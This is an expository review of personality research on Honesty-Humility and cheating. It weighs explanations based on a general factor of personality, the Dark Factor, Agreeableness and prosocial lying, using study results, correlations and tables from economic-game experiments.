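Nevertheless, friends know a fair amount about each other's moral character. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* examined pairs of people who knew each other well and rated both themselves and each other on Honesty-Humility and proneness to guilt. People tended to assume that their friends' morals were like their own. This could create false agreement, because two honest friends who each assumed this would both be right by accident. Even after the researchers allowed for it, people's ratings of themselves agreed moderately well with their friends' ratings of them.

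Agreement between friends shows only that they share a view of someone's reputation, so a harder test is whether their ratings predict behavior. McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) combined the decisions of 276 people in dictator and trust games into one measure of cooperation. Peers' ratings of the participants' altruism and trustworthiness correlated moderately with this measure, as did the participants' ratings of themselves. These correlations appeared in the first session of games but not in the second, so they may not be very robust.

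In two samples totaling 458 people, Pringle, Sun and Carlson's *What is the moral person like?* separated the view of a person's morality that the person and informants share from the views that only one side holds. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, people whom both sides saw as moral gave more in a public goods game. Self-flattery can't easily explain this, because the informants shared the view and the game measured behavior. But PsyPost also reports that the two sides' views overlapped very little, so the shared view covers only a small part of what people say about their own morals. Both studies measured morality or altruism in general instead of Honesty-Humility, so they are indirect evidence about this trait.

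In *From personality to altruistic behavior (and back)*, participants played a dictator game in which neither the recipient nor the experimenter could tell who had given what, so nobody could earn a good reputation by being generous. Honesty-Humility was still the main trait that predicted how much dictators gave. The recipients then judged the Honesty-Humility of the dictators, whom they had never met. Recipients who felt fairly treated judged the dictator to be more honest and humble, and these judgements were related to how the dictators had described themselves. If the self-descriptions were purely invented, they would not predict how much money strangers received.

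Honesty-Humility usually correlates more strongly with other measures when people rate themselves than when peers rate them, and part of the difference may be an artefact. *Examining Equity Sensitivity* compared self-ratings and peer ratings as predictors of how willing people are to give more than they get, as opposed to feeling entitled to more. This willingness correlated at .40 with self-rated Honesty-Humility and .18 with peer-rated Honesty-Humility on one questionnaire, and at .45 and .20 on a second. Participants also rated their own willingness, so self-flattery could raise both of their scores and strengthen the correlation between them, but it could not raise the peers' ratings in the same way. The peer correlations are still above zero, and they may understate the link because friends know less about each other than they know about themselves.

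The peers' ratings were less specific to honesty than the self-ratings were. On the first questionnaire, peer-rated Conscientiousness correlated with the same willingness at .23, slightly more than peer-rated Honesty-Humility did. Among self-ratings, Honesty-Humility had the clearly stronger correlation, at .40 compared with .29. Peers' ratings can therefore show that a good reputation has some basis in fact, but not whether that basis is honesty or good character in general.

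## Could one general factor of desirable personality explain the link?

People who describe themselves as honest also tend to describe themselves as organised, sociable and good-tempered. If a general factor of personality underlies all these qualities, honesty itself may have little to do with why people high in Honesty-Humility cheat less.

### What a general factor of personality would be

Scores on the Big Five traits tend to correlate positively with one another once Neuroticism is reversed. The average correlation is about .20, according to Biderman, McAbee and colleagues (2019), in *Validity of evaluative factors from Big Five and HEXACO questionnaires*. The general factor typically explains between 20 and 60 per cent of the variance in the traits, depending on the questionnaire and the sample, according to Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021), in *Is there a Meaningful General Factor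 of Personality?*

Van der Linden and colleagues believe that the factor is real and amounts to emotional intelligence, meaning an understanding of emotions and social situations and the ability and will to use it. People with more of it should stay calmer, get on better with others and seem more reliable, which would raise several trait scores at once. They cite studies that link the factor to supervisors' ratings of job performance and to delinquency. They also cite a meta-analysis in which Extraversion correlated with job performance at .15, but at −.01 after the researchers removed the general factor. So a link that seems to come from one trait can come from the general factor.

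Other psychologists think that the factor arises because some people agree more readily than others with any statement that sounds good.

A bifactor model represents this idea. Each answer reflects its own trait and, separately, a general factor:

answer = a × trait + b × general factor + remainder

The loadings a and b can differ from item to item. Refusing bribes sounds more admirable than not wanting an expensive car, so b might be .5 for the bribe item and .1 for the car item, although both measure Honesty-Humility. In the older higher-order model, the general factor affects answers only through the traits, which allows less of this variation between items. When b is higher for items that sound more desirable, researchers call the general factor an evaluative factor. A good fit doesn't show whether people who score high on this factor are better than others or only describe themselves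 that way.

### Effects in proportion to loadings

If cheating were linked to the traits only through a general factor, the size of each trait's link would follow from its loading. Let λ be a trait's loading on the general factor. People one standard deviation above average on the trait are then, on average, λ standard deviations above average on the general factor. If one standard deviation of the general factor changes the logarithm of the odds of lying by γ, one standard deviation of the trait should change it by about

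β = γ × λ

For any two traits, γ cancels out:

β₁ / β₂ = λ₁ / λ₂

A trait with twice the loading should therefore have twice the effect. This is approximate for odds ratios, but the error here is only a few per cent.

In the 16 pooled cheating studies, Heck and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.53 for Honesty-Humility and 0.86 for Conscientiousness. On a log scale, the first effect is about 4.2 times the second. The effects of Agreeableness (0.91) and Openness (0.93) were even smaller. Extraversion had an odds ratio of 1.10, so sociable people lied slightly more, if anything. If a general factor explained the link, they should have lied less, because Extraversion is also a desirable trait.

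In *Trait-Specificity Versus Global Positivity*, Thielmann, Rau and Locke gave 2,287 adults in Germany the same 60-item HEXACO questionnaire that the cheating studies used. A principal component analysis of the correlations they report gives Honesty-Humility a loading of .56 and Conscientiousness a loading of .47. The ratio of these loadings is 1.2, compared with 4.2 for the effects above. Extraversion has the highest loading, at .70.

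Job applicants' scores offer a second way to estimate the loadings, because applicants have a reason to make themselves look good. If applying for a job moves everyone up the general factor by the same amount, each trait score should rise in proportion to its loading. *Comparing Job Applicants to Non-applicants* (Anglim, 2017) measured how much higher applicants scored on each trait. The table uses both sources to predict the odds ratios for lying, assuming that the general factor explains the whole effect of Honesty-Humility.

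| Trait | Observed odds ratio (plausible range) | Loading | Odds ratio predicted from loading | Applicants' gap in standard deviations | Odds ratio predicted from gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 0.53 (0.47–0.60) | .56 | 0.53 (fixed) | 0.86 | 0.53 (fixed) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) | .47 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Agreeableness | 0.91 (0.82–1.01) | .56 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
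| Openness | 0.93 (0.83–1.03) | .38 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Emotionality | 1.02 (0.92–1.14) | −.34 | 1.47 | −0.14 | 1.11 |
| Extraversion | 1.10 (0.98–1.23) | .70 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The applicants' gaps correctly predict almost no effect for Openness and Emotionality. But for Conscientiousness, Agreeableness and Extraversion, both sets of predictions are far outside the plausible ranges. If a general factor explained the link, agreeable and outgoing people would cheat about as rarely as people high in Honesty-Humility.

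Setting γ to match Honesty-Humility alone may bias the test against the general factor. A fairer test uses the value of γ that best fits all six traits at once. With the loadings in the table, that value predicts an odds ratio of 0.86 for Honesty-Humility and 0.82 for Extraversion. The predictions for the other four traits then fall within their plausible ranges, but the actual effect of Honesty-Humility is much stronger than predicted, and Extraversion shows no sign of the predicted protective effect.

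### How far the test can be trusted

The test assumes that the links are roughly linear and that loadings from one German sample apply to the people in the cheating studies. Loadings also depend on the method, since principal components analysis usually gives higher ones than factor analysis.

Extraversion allows a check that doesn't depend on these estimates. Even with the most favourable plausible values (0.98 for Extraversion and 0.60 for Honesty-Humility), Extraversion's effect is only 4 per cent as large as Honesty-Humility's. Since no loading can exceed 1, Extraversion's loading could be at most .04. If only the general factor connected the traits, Extraversion would correlate with each of the others at .04 or less. In the German sample, its correlations with the other desirable traits, including low Emotionality, were higher, between .12 and .25.

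Measurement error can't explain the mismatch either. The six scales in the pooled studies had similar reliabilities, from .72 for Agreeableness to .81 for Extraversion. Differences of this size could change the ratio between two effects by about 6 per cent, not by a factor of four.

The general factor might explain only part of the link, with honesty explaining the rest. All six scales should measure the general factor to some extent, so adding the other five to the model should have weakened the effect of Honesty-Humility. When Heck and colleagues did this, the odds ratio for Honesty-Humility remained 0.53, while those for Extraversion and Agreeableness were 1.14 and 1.09, slightly in the direction of more lying. The data were about 413 times as probable under a model with Honesty-Humility alone as under the model with all six traits. The general factor could still contribute a little, because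 the scales don't measure it perfectly.

The Big Five results, which come from only 1,650 responses, are less clearly at odds with a general factor. The estimates for Agreeableness (0.75), Openness (0.80), Conscientiousness (0.85) and Neuroticism (1.18) were all in the direction expected under a general factor, though only the evidence for Agreeableness was strong. The estimate for Extraversion (1.11) was again in the opposite direction, with a plausible range that included a modest protective effect. But once Honesty-Humility was in the model, the Big Five traits as a group added nothing useful.

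Heck and colleagues mention another reason to look at the whole pattern of correlations. The psychologist Paul Meehl warned that in the social sciences everything correlates to some extent with everything else, so a single link between a desirable trait and good conduct is weak support for any theory. It is harder to explain one strong link and five weak or absent ones by this general tendency.

### Does the HEXACO questionnaire contain a general factor?

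The proportionality test assumes that a general factor exists, which several psychologists deny. Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Higher-order factors of personality*, showed that trait scales can correlate without a general factor, because some narrow traits are blends of two broad ones. Friendliness towards strangers, for example, may reflect both Extraversion and Agreeableness.

Suppose that Extraversion and Agreeableness are unrelated, and that an Extraversion scale has two facets. One reflects only Extraversion, and the other reflects Extraversion plus half as much Agreeableness. If X and A stand for a person's positions on the two traits, the total score is 2X + 0.5A. Its correlation with Agreeableness is

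0.5 / √(2² + 0.5²) = .24

The two scales are now related, although the traits are not. In three samples, Ashton and colleagues found that a model with blends fitted answers to the Big Five Aspect Scales better than a model with higher-order factors. They also found uncorrelated sets of markers for the six traits in the HEXACO questionnaire. Researchers can therefore measure Honesty-Humility without also measuring general positivity, although the ordinary scales may not do so.

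Van der Linden and colleagues object that this approach removes the correlations between facets without explaining them. They compare it to removing the correlations between questionnaire items and then looking for the Big Five, which would disappear too. The objection has some force, because a general factor might produce the blended facets. But the blend model does offer an explanation, since it traces the correlations to pairs of traits, and it did better in Ashton and colleagues' comparison of the two models.

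De Vries (2011), in *No evidence for a General Factor of Personality in the HEXACO Personality Inventory*, analysed two samples. Depending on the method, he found either no general factor in the HEXACO questionnaire or one that was uncorrelated with the general factors in Big Five questionnaires. The second result is as much of a problem for the theory as the first, because if everyone had some amount of a general quality such as emotional intelligence, people who scored high on it in one questionnaire should also score high in another.

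*Phenotypic and Genetic Relations Between the HEXACO Dimensions and Trait Emotional Intelligence* reports that Veselka and colleagues extracted a general factor from the six HEXACO traits in 2009. Extracting a factor is easy, however, because any set of scores has a largest component. If the six traits were unrelated, that component would explain 17 per cent of the variance. In the German sample it explains 27 per cent, so the traits have something in common, but not much.

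Honesty-Humility does not seem to be central to the general factor. In that sample, its loading equals Agreeableness's and is clearly below Extraversion's. In a separate study of 1,370 Australian adults, Anglim, Morse and colleagues compared the HEXACO traits with self-rated emotional intelligence. Extraversion had the strongest correlation, at .67, followed by Openness at .39 and Conscientiousness at .35. If the general factor is emotional intelligence, as Van der Linden and colleagues argue, it is most closely related to Extraversion, which doesn't predict less cheating.

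The evidence for an evaluative factor in answers to individual items is stronger. Biderman, McAbee and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Evaluative Content of Personality Questionnaires Using Bifactor Models*, fitted bifactor models to a Big Five questionnaire and the HEXACO questionnaire, allowing for people responding differently to items worded in opposite directions. Other people separately judged whether each item would make someone look good or bad. In both questionnaires, items that made someone look better tended to have higher loadings on the general factor.

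The factor also seems to reflect how people feel about themselves. People who scored high on it in that study had higher self-esteem, more positive moods and less depression. Removing the factor weakened the links between the trait scores and these measures. Someone in a low mood may well rate herself unfavourably on everything, including honesty, without being any more likely to steal. Mood could therefore add noise to Honesty-Humility scores and make their link with behaviour look weaker than it is.

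Rewording the items can also reduce the factor. Bäckström and colleagues rewrote Big Five items in more neutral language, and Anglim reports that the average loading on the general factor fell from 0.56 to 0.09. Van der Linden and colleagues reply that the factor never vanishes completely, and that neutral wording may remove real differences in how well people behave.

### Why job applicants look more honest

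Anglim's study shows how much the evaluative factor can affect Honesty-Humility scores. It compared 1,613 people who completed the 200-item HEXACO questionnaire as part of a job application with 1,613 people of similar age and sex who completed it for research. The applicants scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on Honesty-Humility. The gap was largest for the Fairness facet (0.86) and smallest for Sincerity (0.50).

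A smaller group of 260 applicants and 347 non-applicants later completed another HEXACO questionnaire purely for research, on average 1.6 years after the first. The gap in Honesty-Humility between them fell from 0.68 to 0.07, so nearly all of it had come from the situation rather than from applicants being more honest people.

Anglim then added an evaluative factor to the statistical model. The average gap between applicants and non-applicants across Honesty-Humility, Extraversion, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness fell from 0.88 to 0.30, so the factor explained about two thirds of it. Applicants scored 1.31 standard deviations higher on the factor. Among non-applicants, the average absolute correlation between the six traits fell from .37 to .13.

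These results give the sceptics considerable support. Honesty-Humility scores can rise sharply when people have something to gain, and most of the rise seems to come from a general effort to look good rather than a specific claim to be honest. An employer therefore can't assume that a high-scoring applicant is honest. The evaluative factor also appears in low-stakes research, where it accounts for much of the overlap between Honesty-Humility and other traits.

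This doesn't show that the factor explains who cheats. Anglim's study didn't measure cheating, and participants in cheating tasks usually have no job at stake when they describe themselves. Anglim counted people as faking if their first answers were much more favourable than their later ones would predict. By this rule, 30 per cent of applicants were faking, but only 3.5 per cent of non-applicants. However, this check would miss someone who always exaggerates.

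The applicants probably exaggerated by different amounts, which can weaken predictions in a way that an equal rise in everyone's scores would not. Their facet scores were more tightly bunched than the non-applicants', with standard deviations about 80 per cent as large. Anglim thinks this is mainly because people with low scores exaggerate most. If so, researchers who measure Honesty-Humility during hiring should find a weaker link with later misconduct.

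Anglim also leaves open whether the evaluative factor is mostly bias or partly reflects real differences in how well people behave. Removing the factor from Honesty-Humility scores could therefore remove some real differences in honesty, as correcting for impression management can.

### Do honest people just think well of everyone?

General positivity can also affect how people see others. Someone who rates herself as honest may also rate strangers as honest, perhaps only because she views everyone favourably in every respect. If Honesty-Humility were only general positivity, controlling for how favourably people judge strangers overall should remove the link between their own honesty and the honesty they see in others.

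Thielmann and colleagues tested this with the 2,287 German adults. About five and a half months after completing the HEXACO questionnaire, participants rated themselves and ten strangers on six pairs of adjectives, such as "greedy, dishonest" against "modest, sincere". They saw only screenshots of the strangers' Facebook profiles. Everyone rated the same ten strangers, so differences in those ratings had to come from the participants.

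Judgements of strangers had a strong general component. Participants who judged the strangers to be more honest also tended to judge them to be more agreeable, with a correlation of .73. The researchers therefore estimated how favourably each participant judged the strangers across all six traits and held this constant.

| Trait | Link between self-rating and judgement of strangers | After correction for positivity |
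|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | .19 | .14 |
| Agreeableness | .17 | −.03 |

The link disappeared for Agreeableness but mostly remained for Honesty-Humility, so people who call themselves honest seem to expect honesty in particular from others. But when the researchers used scores from the full HEXACO questionnaire instead of the adjectives, the link for Honesty-Humility was only .08 before the correction and .05 after it, both below the .10 minimum they had set in advance for a meaningful correlation. The adjective ratings of Honesty-Humility correlated with the questionnaire scores at only .36, so the two did not measure quite the same thing.

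On the HEXACO questionnaire, a generally favourable view of strangers correlated more strongly with Extraversion (.23) and Agreeableness (.20) than with Honesty-Humility (.10). Neither Extraversion nor Agreeableness clearly predicts who will lie about a coin toss.

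## Is there a general factor of bad character behind low Honesty-Humility?

The evidence on cheating counts against a general factor that covers every desirable trait, because outgoing people lie roughly as often as anyone else. But it is consistent with a narrower factor of moral character. People who lie for money may also tend to be callous, spiteful and manipulative, and a single disposition to put oneself first at other people's expense could explain all of these tendencies. Honesty-Humility would then predict cheating only because it measures that disposition.

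### The Dark Factor

Psychologists have described many malevolent or "dark" traits. The best known are narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, together called the Dark Triad. Others include sadism (pleasure in other people's suffering) and spitefulness (a readiness to harm others even when it also harms oneself). People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the rest. In 2018, Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, who also produced much of the evidence on Honesty-Humility and cheating, proposed that all dark traits share a common core. They called it the Dark Factor of Personality, or D.

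They defined D as a general tendency to pursue one's own benefit at other people's expense, together with beliefs that justify doing so. The benefit can be money, status or enjoyment. A person high in D may disregard the harm to others, accept it, or cause it on purpose. One such belief is that mistreated people have usually brought it on themselves.

Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and low Honesty-Humility*, extracted D from 93 items in nine questionnaires. The questionnaires measured egoism, Machiavellianism, moral disengagement (excusing one's own wrongdoing), narcissism, entitlement, psychopathy, sadism, self-interest and spitefulness. They used a bifactor model, in which D affects all 93 items and each of nine specific factors affects only the items of one questionnaire. The model keeps all ten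 factors uncorrelated, so the specific factor for sadism, for example, contains only what the sadism items share with one another and not with the other questionnaires.

In *Manoeuvering through the jangle jungle* (Horsten, 2023), D accounts for 18 to 74 per cent of the common variance in a dark trait, depending on the trait, with a median of 54 per cent. Once researchers remove D, what remains of most dark traits predicts little or nothing about cheating or about giving in the dictator game.

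In the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define the 'dark core of personality'*, Zettler compares D to general intelligence, because people who do well on one kind of intelligence test also tend to do well on others. But a shared factor doesn't prove the traits have a single cause. Some dark-trait questionnaires ask about nearly the same things, and psychopathy and spitefulness correlated at .84 after correction for measurement error. Two scales with such similar content would share a factor regardless of what makes people spiteful.

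### One trait under two names?

D sounds a lot like low Honesty-Humility, the tendency to flatter, cheat, want wealth and feel superior. If the two are the same, psychologists may be mistaking one trait with two names for two traits, an error called the jangle fallacy.

The idea that low Honesty-Humility is what dark traits have in common is older than D. In a study of 164 people, Lee and Ashton (2004) found that Honesty-Humility correlated at −.72 with psychopathy, −.57 with Machiavellianism and −.53 with narcissism. Hodson and colleagues (2018), a team that included Lee and Ashton, estimated the common core of the Dark Triad statistically and found that it shared up to 90 per cent of its variance with low Honesty-Humility, or a correlation of about .95. Flakus (2025), in *The dark core and honesty-humility*, used a wider range of Dark Triad questionnaires and again found a nearly perfect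 correlation, but also some evidence that the core and Honesty-Humility relate differently to vengefulness. The 677 participants in that study were mostly women in their early twenties.

A 2020 meta-analysis by Howard and Van Zandt supports a weaker claim. According to Horsten and colleagues, it found that low Honesty-Humility and the Dark Triad overlap heavily but not completely, which suggests that they share a common basis but are not identical.

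The overlap with D itself is smaller than 90 per cent. Across their four studies, Horsten and colleagues estimated that D and low Honesty-Humility share about 66 per cent of their variance, a correlation of .81. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 80 per cent of people in the upper half of D would also be in the lower half of Honesty-Humility. If the two shared 90 per cent of their variance, that figure would be about 90 per cent.

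The two estimates are compatible because D covers more than the Dark Triad. It also includes sadism and spite, which have less to do with greed or self-importance. The correlation also depends on the questionnaires. It was between .80 and .87 in three of the studies by Horsten and colleagues but only .63 in the fourth, which used a 16-item measure of D. They also cite unpublished work in which the overlap was much smaller when the measure of D made people choose between statements instead of rating their agreement with each one. Part of the usual overlap may therefore come from the way people fill in rating scales.

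Two things can correlate at .81 and still be distinct. Horsten and colleagues point out that foot length and body weight, which are different measurements, correlate at .82 in males. A better test is whether D and Honesty-Humility predict different things.

### Beliefs, empathy and status

The definitions suggest where D and low Honesty-Humility might differ. Low Honesty-Humility includes the belief that you are superior and deserve special treatment, but D includes any belief that could excuse harming others, such as the belief that everyone else is out to exploit you. D also includes a lack of empathy, which the HEXACO model places under Emotionality. Low Honesty-Humility also includes a desire for luxury and admiration, which is not central to D.

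People low in Honesty-Humility would also be expected to harm others mainly as a by-product of getting what they want. D also covers harming others for its own sake, even at a loss to oneself. One item used to measure D describes gladly paying a small sum to see a disliked classmate fail a final exam.

Horsten and colleagues tested these predictions in three studies, which they registered in advance. The table shows the correlations after correction for measurement error.

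| Outcome | Participants | D | Low Honesty-Humility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire for social recognition | 313 | .58 | .74 |
| Paying to reduce a stranger's money | 313 | .13 | .19 |
| Distrust | 508 | .47 | .27 |
| Belief that the world is threatening | 508 | .18 | .11 |
| Callousness | 485 | .86 | .54 |
| Concern for others' feelings | 485 | −.76 | −.41 |
| Taking others' perspective | 485 | −.60 | −.33 |

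D and low Honesty-Humility differ most clearly in empathy. When the researchers used both traits to predict callousness, D had a weight of .85 and low Honesty-Humility had a weight close to zero. So people low in Honesty-Humility are more callous than average, but apparently only to the extent that they are also high in D. This result is partly due to how D is defined and measured. Its definition includes a lack of empathy, and one of the items used to measure it is about feeling sorry when one upsets people.

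The result for distrust is more informative. D had a weight of .75 and low Honesty-Humility a weight of −.35, so among people with the same level of D, those lower in Honesty-Humility were somewhat less distrustful. Removing the one D item about trust made no real difference. The negative weight agrees with the finding from economic games that people low in Honesty-Humility defect out of temptation rather than fear of being exploited.

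The exception was the only outcome that measured behaviour. Participants made nine choices about dividing points between themselves and a stranger, with 100 points worth €5, and in most of them they could give up some of their own points to reduce the stranger's. The researchers paid out one choice at random. They expected D to predict these choices better than Honesty-Humility, but both correlations were small, and in the corrected results that Horsten summarises, only Honesty-Humility improved the prediction. Horsten and colleagues suggest that hurting a stranger may have given participants little pleasure because they couldn't see the effect. Horsten still calls the result a major limitation, because it means the differences between the two traits appeared only in what people said about themselves.

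Horsten and colleagues also used data from a German panel to see how well D and Honesty-Humility predicted dark traits almost four years later. In 2014, 1,261 people completed the questionnaires, and 470 of them did so again in 2018. When predicting a dark trait, such as spitefulness, the researchers left that trait's items out of the measure of D. In the corrected results, D explained between 8 and 20 per cent of the variance in each of the nine traits beyond what Honesty-Humility explained. Honesty-Humility explained between 10 and 26 per cent beyond D, but only for narcissism, entitlement and self-interest.

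This comparison favours D because, even without the items for the predicted trait, D was still based on eight other questionnaires about dark traits, some of which resemble the one left out. The analysis also did not control for people's 2014 scores on the predicted trait, so it can't show that D makes people more spiteful or callous over time. But it does show that Honesty-Humility misses some of what these questionnaires measure, and that people low in Honesty-Humility want some things for themselves that D doesn't capture.

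### Is the Dark Factor a blend of Agreeableness items?

Some Big Five researchers think D is just the low end of Agreeableness. To test this, Moshagen, Horsten and others measured Agreeableness with five questionnaires and extracted what these had in common. This general Agreeableness factor correlated at −.64 with D. They then compared how well the two predicted seven outcomes, including proneness to guilt, internet trolling and a test of dishonest behaviour. Adding D to Agreeableness improved the prediction of all but one outcome, though D typically explained only about an additional 7 per cent of the variance. Agreeableness predicted concern for others' feelings much better than D did, explaining an additional 39 per cent of the variance.

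Vize and Lynam replied in 2021 that the test measured Agreeableness too narrowly, with too little about modesty and straightforwardness. They recommended a broader scale that combines items from several Agreeableness questionnaires with items from the HEXACO scales for Honesty-Humility, Agreeableness and Altruism. Vize and colleagues had found that this scale shared about 90 per cent of its variance with D, and that a factor analysis of the items for both produced one factor instead of two.

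Horsten and colleagues objected that a scale this broad no longer measures Agreeableness in the Big Five sense, where the five traits are supposed to be largely independent. The blend correlated with Conscientiousness at up to .57. In a new study, they preregistered which outcomes each measure should predict better. D better predicted harming others and beliefs that justify harm, while the blend better predicted friendliness and the wish to be close to people. The two shared only 34 per cent of their variance in this study.

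The difference between 90 and 34 per cent is large, and it is odd that the blend overlapped with D less than Honesty-Humility did, since the blend contains Honesty-Humility items. The overlap must depend heavily on which items researchers choose and how they model them, so we can't tell from either figure how similar the two measures are. The new test does show that they aren't interchangeable, since each predicted some outcomes better than the other did.

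Both sides have reasonable standards of evidence. The critics compare how two measures behave across many outcomes, while Horsten and colleagues look for outcomes where theory says they should differ. A few well-chosen differences are enough to show that two traits are not identical, but not how different they are overall, because the researchers picked outcomes where they expected a difference. Horsten accepts that there is no agreed cut-off and suggests treating similarity as a matter of degree.

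Scholz (2022), in *Beyond low Agreeableness*, proposes dividing the traits that clinical psychologists call antagonistic into three groups. Those that mainly concern feelings are closest to Big Five Agreeableness, those that mainly concern behaviour are closest to Honesty-Humility, and those that mainly concern beliefs are closest to D. The results for empathy fit this division, since Agreeableness was the best predictor of concern for others, followed by D and then Honesty-Humility.

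### Which part of bad character predicts cheating?

If D explains why people low in Honesty-Humility cheat, other traits related to D should predict cheating too. The proportionality test used for the general factor of personality can check this. In their meta-analysis *The Place of the "Dark Triad" in General Models of Personality*, Schreiber and Marcus (2020) found that Honesty-Humility loaded −.69 on the common core of the Dark Triad, a rough stand-in for D, while HEXACO Agreeableness loaded −.39 and Conscientiousness −.17.

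If the dark core explained all of Honesty-Humility's effect in the pooled cheating studies (an odds ratio of 0.53), the odds ratio for Conscientiousness should be

0.53^(.17 / .69) = 0.86

which is exactly what Heck and colleagues observed. A factor of bad character therefore does better here than a general factor of desirable personality, which predicted a much stronger effect for Conscientiousness. It also has no need to predict that outgoing people cheat less.

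The same calculation for Agreeableness gives 0.70, well outside the plausible range around the observed 0.91. Quarrelsome and vengeful people tend to be higher in D, yet they cheat little more than others. The HEXACO traits' correlations with D itself (−.80 for Honesty-Humility and −.45 for Agreeableness) also predict 0.70. This test is rough because the figures come from different samples, but it suggests that the part of D that matters for cheating is mostly the part it shares with Honesty-Humility, and that bad temper adds little.

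The evidence therefore suggests that Honesty-Humility is separate from some desirable traits but not others. People who score high on it aren't necessarily outgoing, orderly or even patient, but they tend to be less callous, manipulative and spiteful. This is partly because the questionnaire measures exploitation more than truthfulness. Someone who never takes advantage of anyone but often tells harmless lies could score high on Honesty-Humility and low on D, so we can't tell from the overlap between the two whether truthful people also tend to have good character in other ways.

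Economic games could distinguish D from Honesty-Humility more clearly than questionnaires have. Low Honesty-Humility did not predict defection in a stag hunt, but D should, because people high in D expect the worst of others. If D did not predict defection either, the distrust that separates the two traits in questionnaires would make little difference to how people treat each other.

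## When do people high in Honesty-Humility lie?

In an ordinary cheating task, lying also means taking money, so someone who truthfully reports a losing coin toss may dislike deceiving people or may only dislike profiting at someone else's expense. To tell these motives apart, researchers study prosocial lies, which benefit someone other than the liar, such as praising a friend's dreadful singing or covering for a colleague's mistake.

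Psychologists disagree about what to expect of high scorers in such cases. As Thielmann recounts, Lee and Ashton wrote in 2020 that the trait is mainly an unwillingness to deceive or exploit people for one's own gain, not a refusal to ever lie. Fleeson and colleagues suggested in 2022 that high scorers' honesty "may be only a side effect of benevolence". If Lee and Ashton are right, Honesty-Humility should predict little about lying when the liar has nothing to gain. If Fleeson and colleagues are right, high scorers should lie more than other people when a lie helps someone in need. If the trait is truthfulness, they should lie less than other people no matter who benefits.

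### Lying for a charity or a poor stranger

In *Cheating to benefit others?*, Thielmann and four colleagues varied who received the money from a false report. In their first study, 775 people in Germany privately tossed a coin twice and reported whether it had landed on their chosen side both times (a one-in-four chance). A "yes" earned €5 for the participant, another participant or a well-known children's charity, depending on the group.

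The second study used only individuals as recipients, because a charity differs from a person in more than neediness. In Britain, 737 people with average household incomes each thought of a number from 1 to 8 and said whether it matched the number on their screen. A "yes" earned £4 for the participant, for someone else with an average income, or for someone below the poverty line.

| Country | Who received the money | Estimated share prepared to lie | Odds ratio for Honesty-Humility (plausible range) |
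|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The participant | 36% | 0.77 (0.54–1.10) |
| Germany | Another participant | 31% | 0.65 (0.41–1.01) |
| Germany | A children's charity | 31% | 0.92 (0.63–1.35) |
| Britain | The participant | 47% | 0.64 (0.47–0.86) |
| Britain | A person with an average income | 31% | 0.67 (0.48–0.95) |
| Britain | A person in poverty | 39% | 0.59 (0.42–0.83) |

The researchers expected the link to weaken as the moral case for lying grew stronger. In Germany, it almost disappeared when the charity benefited, but the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. In Britain, the link was if anything strongest when the money went to a poor person. The German Research Foundation's project summary mentions an exception for a lie that helped people in need. This is probably the charity result, which the British study did not reproduce.

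Most high scorers stayed honest, but some lied. If 39 per cent of people with average scores would lie for a poor stranger, an odds ratio of 0.59 means that about 27 per cent of people one standard deviation above average would, compared with 52 per cent of people one standard deviation below.

Oddly, so many low scorers lied when they had nothing to gain. Thielmann suggests that they may lie out of habit or find lying easy to justify. A lie that helps someone else might even let them feel generous.

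The researchers could have missed a modest weakening of the link, because they chose the size of the British sample to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a link that disappeared when the recipient was poor. In data from a 2017 experiment by Klein and colleagues, Honesty-Humility correlated at −.35 with lying for oneself but only −.16 with lying for another participant.

The design also doesn't separate an objection to lying from an objection to taking money under false pretences, even for someone else. Every false "yes" cost the researchers money, even when a charity or a poor person received it, so someone with either objection would have stayed honest in every group. The results are evidence against the idea that high scorers are honest only out of benevolence, but they don't show that high scorers would refuse to tell a lie that takes nothing from anyone.

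### A game in which the truth betrays a partner

In *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness*, Ścigała, Schild and Zettler (2020) devised a game with lies of that kind. It begins like an ordinary trust game. The trustor has £10 and passes either all of it or £1 to the trustee, and the researchers triple the amount passed, so passing all of it creates a pot of £30. The trustee then rolls a die on an outside website, where the researchers can't see the result, and the number she reports determines how the two players divide the pot.

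| Reported number | Trustee receives | Trustor receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | £30 |
| 2 | £6 | £24 |
| 3 | £12 | £18 |
| 4 | £18 | £12 |
| 5 | £24 | £6 |
| 6 | £30 | £0 |

A trustee who rolls a six and reports it truthfully leaves nothing for a person who entrusted her with all their money. She can avoid this only by lying. Her lie makes only her poorer and costs the researchers nothing, because the pot stays the same size whatever she reports.

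Too few sixes in a group suggest that some people denied rolling one. If a share u of the group would deny a six, and nobody falsely claims one, the share who report a six is

(1 − u) / 6

The three studies had 7,080 participants in total. Ścigała and colleagues compared the tenth of each sample that scored highest in Honesty-Humility with the tenth that scored lowest.

| Study | Participants | Highest tenth: estimated share who would deny a six | Lowest tenth |
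|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, trustor passed £10 | 852 | 57% (22–86%) | 14% (0–51%) |
| Britain, trustor passed £1 | 861 | 10% (0–44%) | 11% (0–44%) |
| United States, trustor passed $10 | 2,230 | 6% (0–30%) | 6% (0–30%) |
| Britain again, trustor passed £10 | 3,137 | 28% (4–48%) | 5% (0–22%) |

In both British samples, some of the highest scorers seem to have lied at their own expense when their partner had trusted them fully, but not when the partner had passed only £1. Low scorers showed no such pattern.

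These percentages are based on small numbers. The highest tenth of the first group was about 85 people, who would be expected to roll about 14 sixes. An estimate of 57 per cent means that they reported about 6, so the finding depends on a shortfall of roughly 8 sixes. In the larger British study, the shortfall was about 15 out of an expected 52.

There are other reasons for caution. Ścigała and colleagues preregistered all three studies but departed from their plans in most of the analyses, and they chose to focus on the highest-scoring tenth after looking at the data. In the last study, the highest-scoring quarter and half showed no sign of denying sixes. The American sample didn't show the effect, but its participants told more selfish lies overall, which could have hidden a few generous ones.

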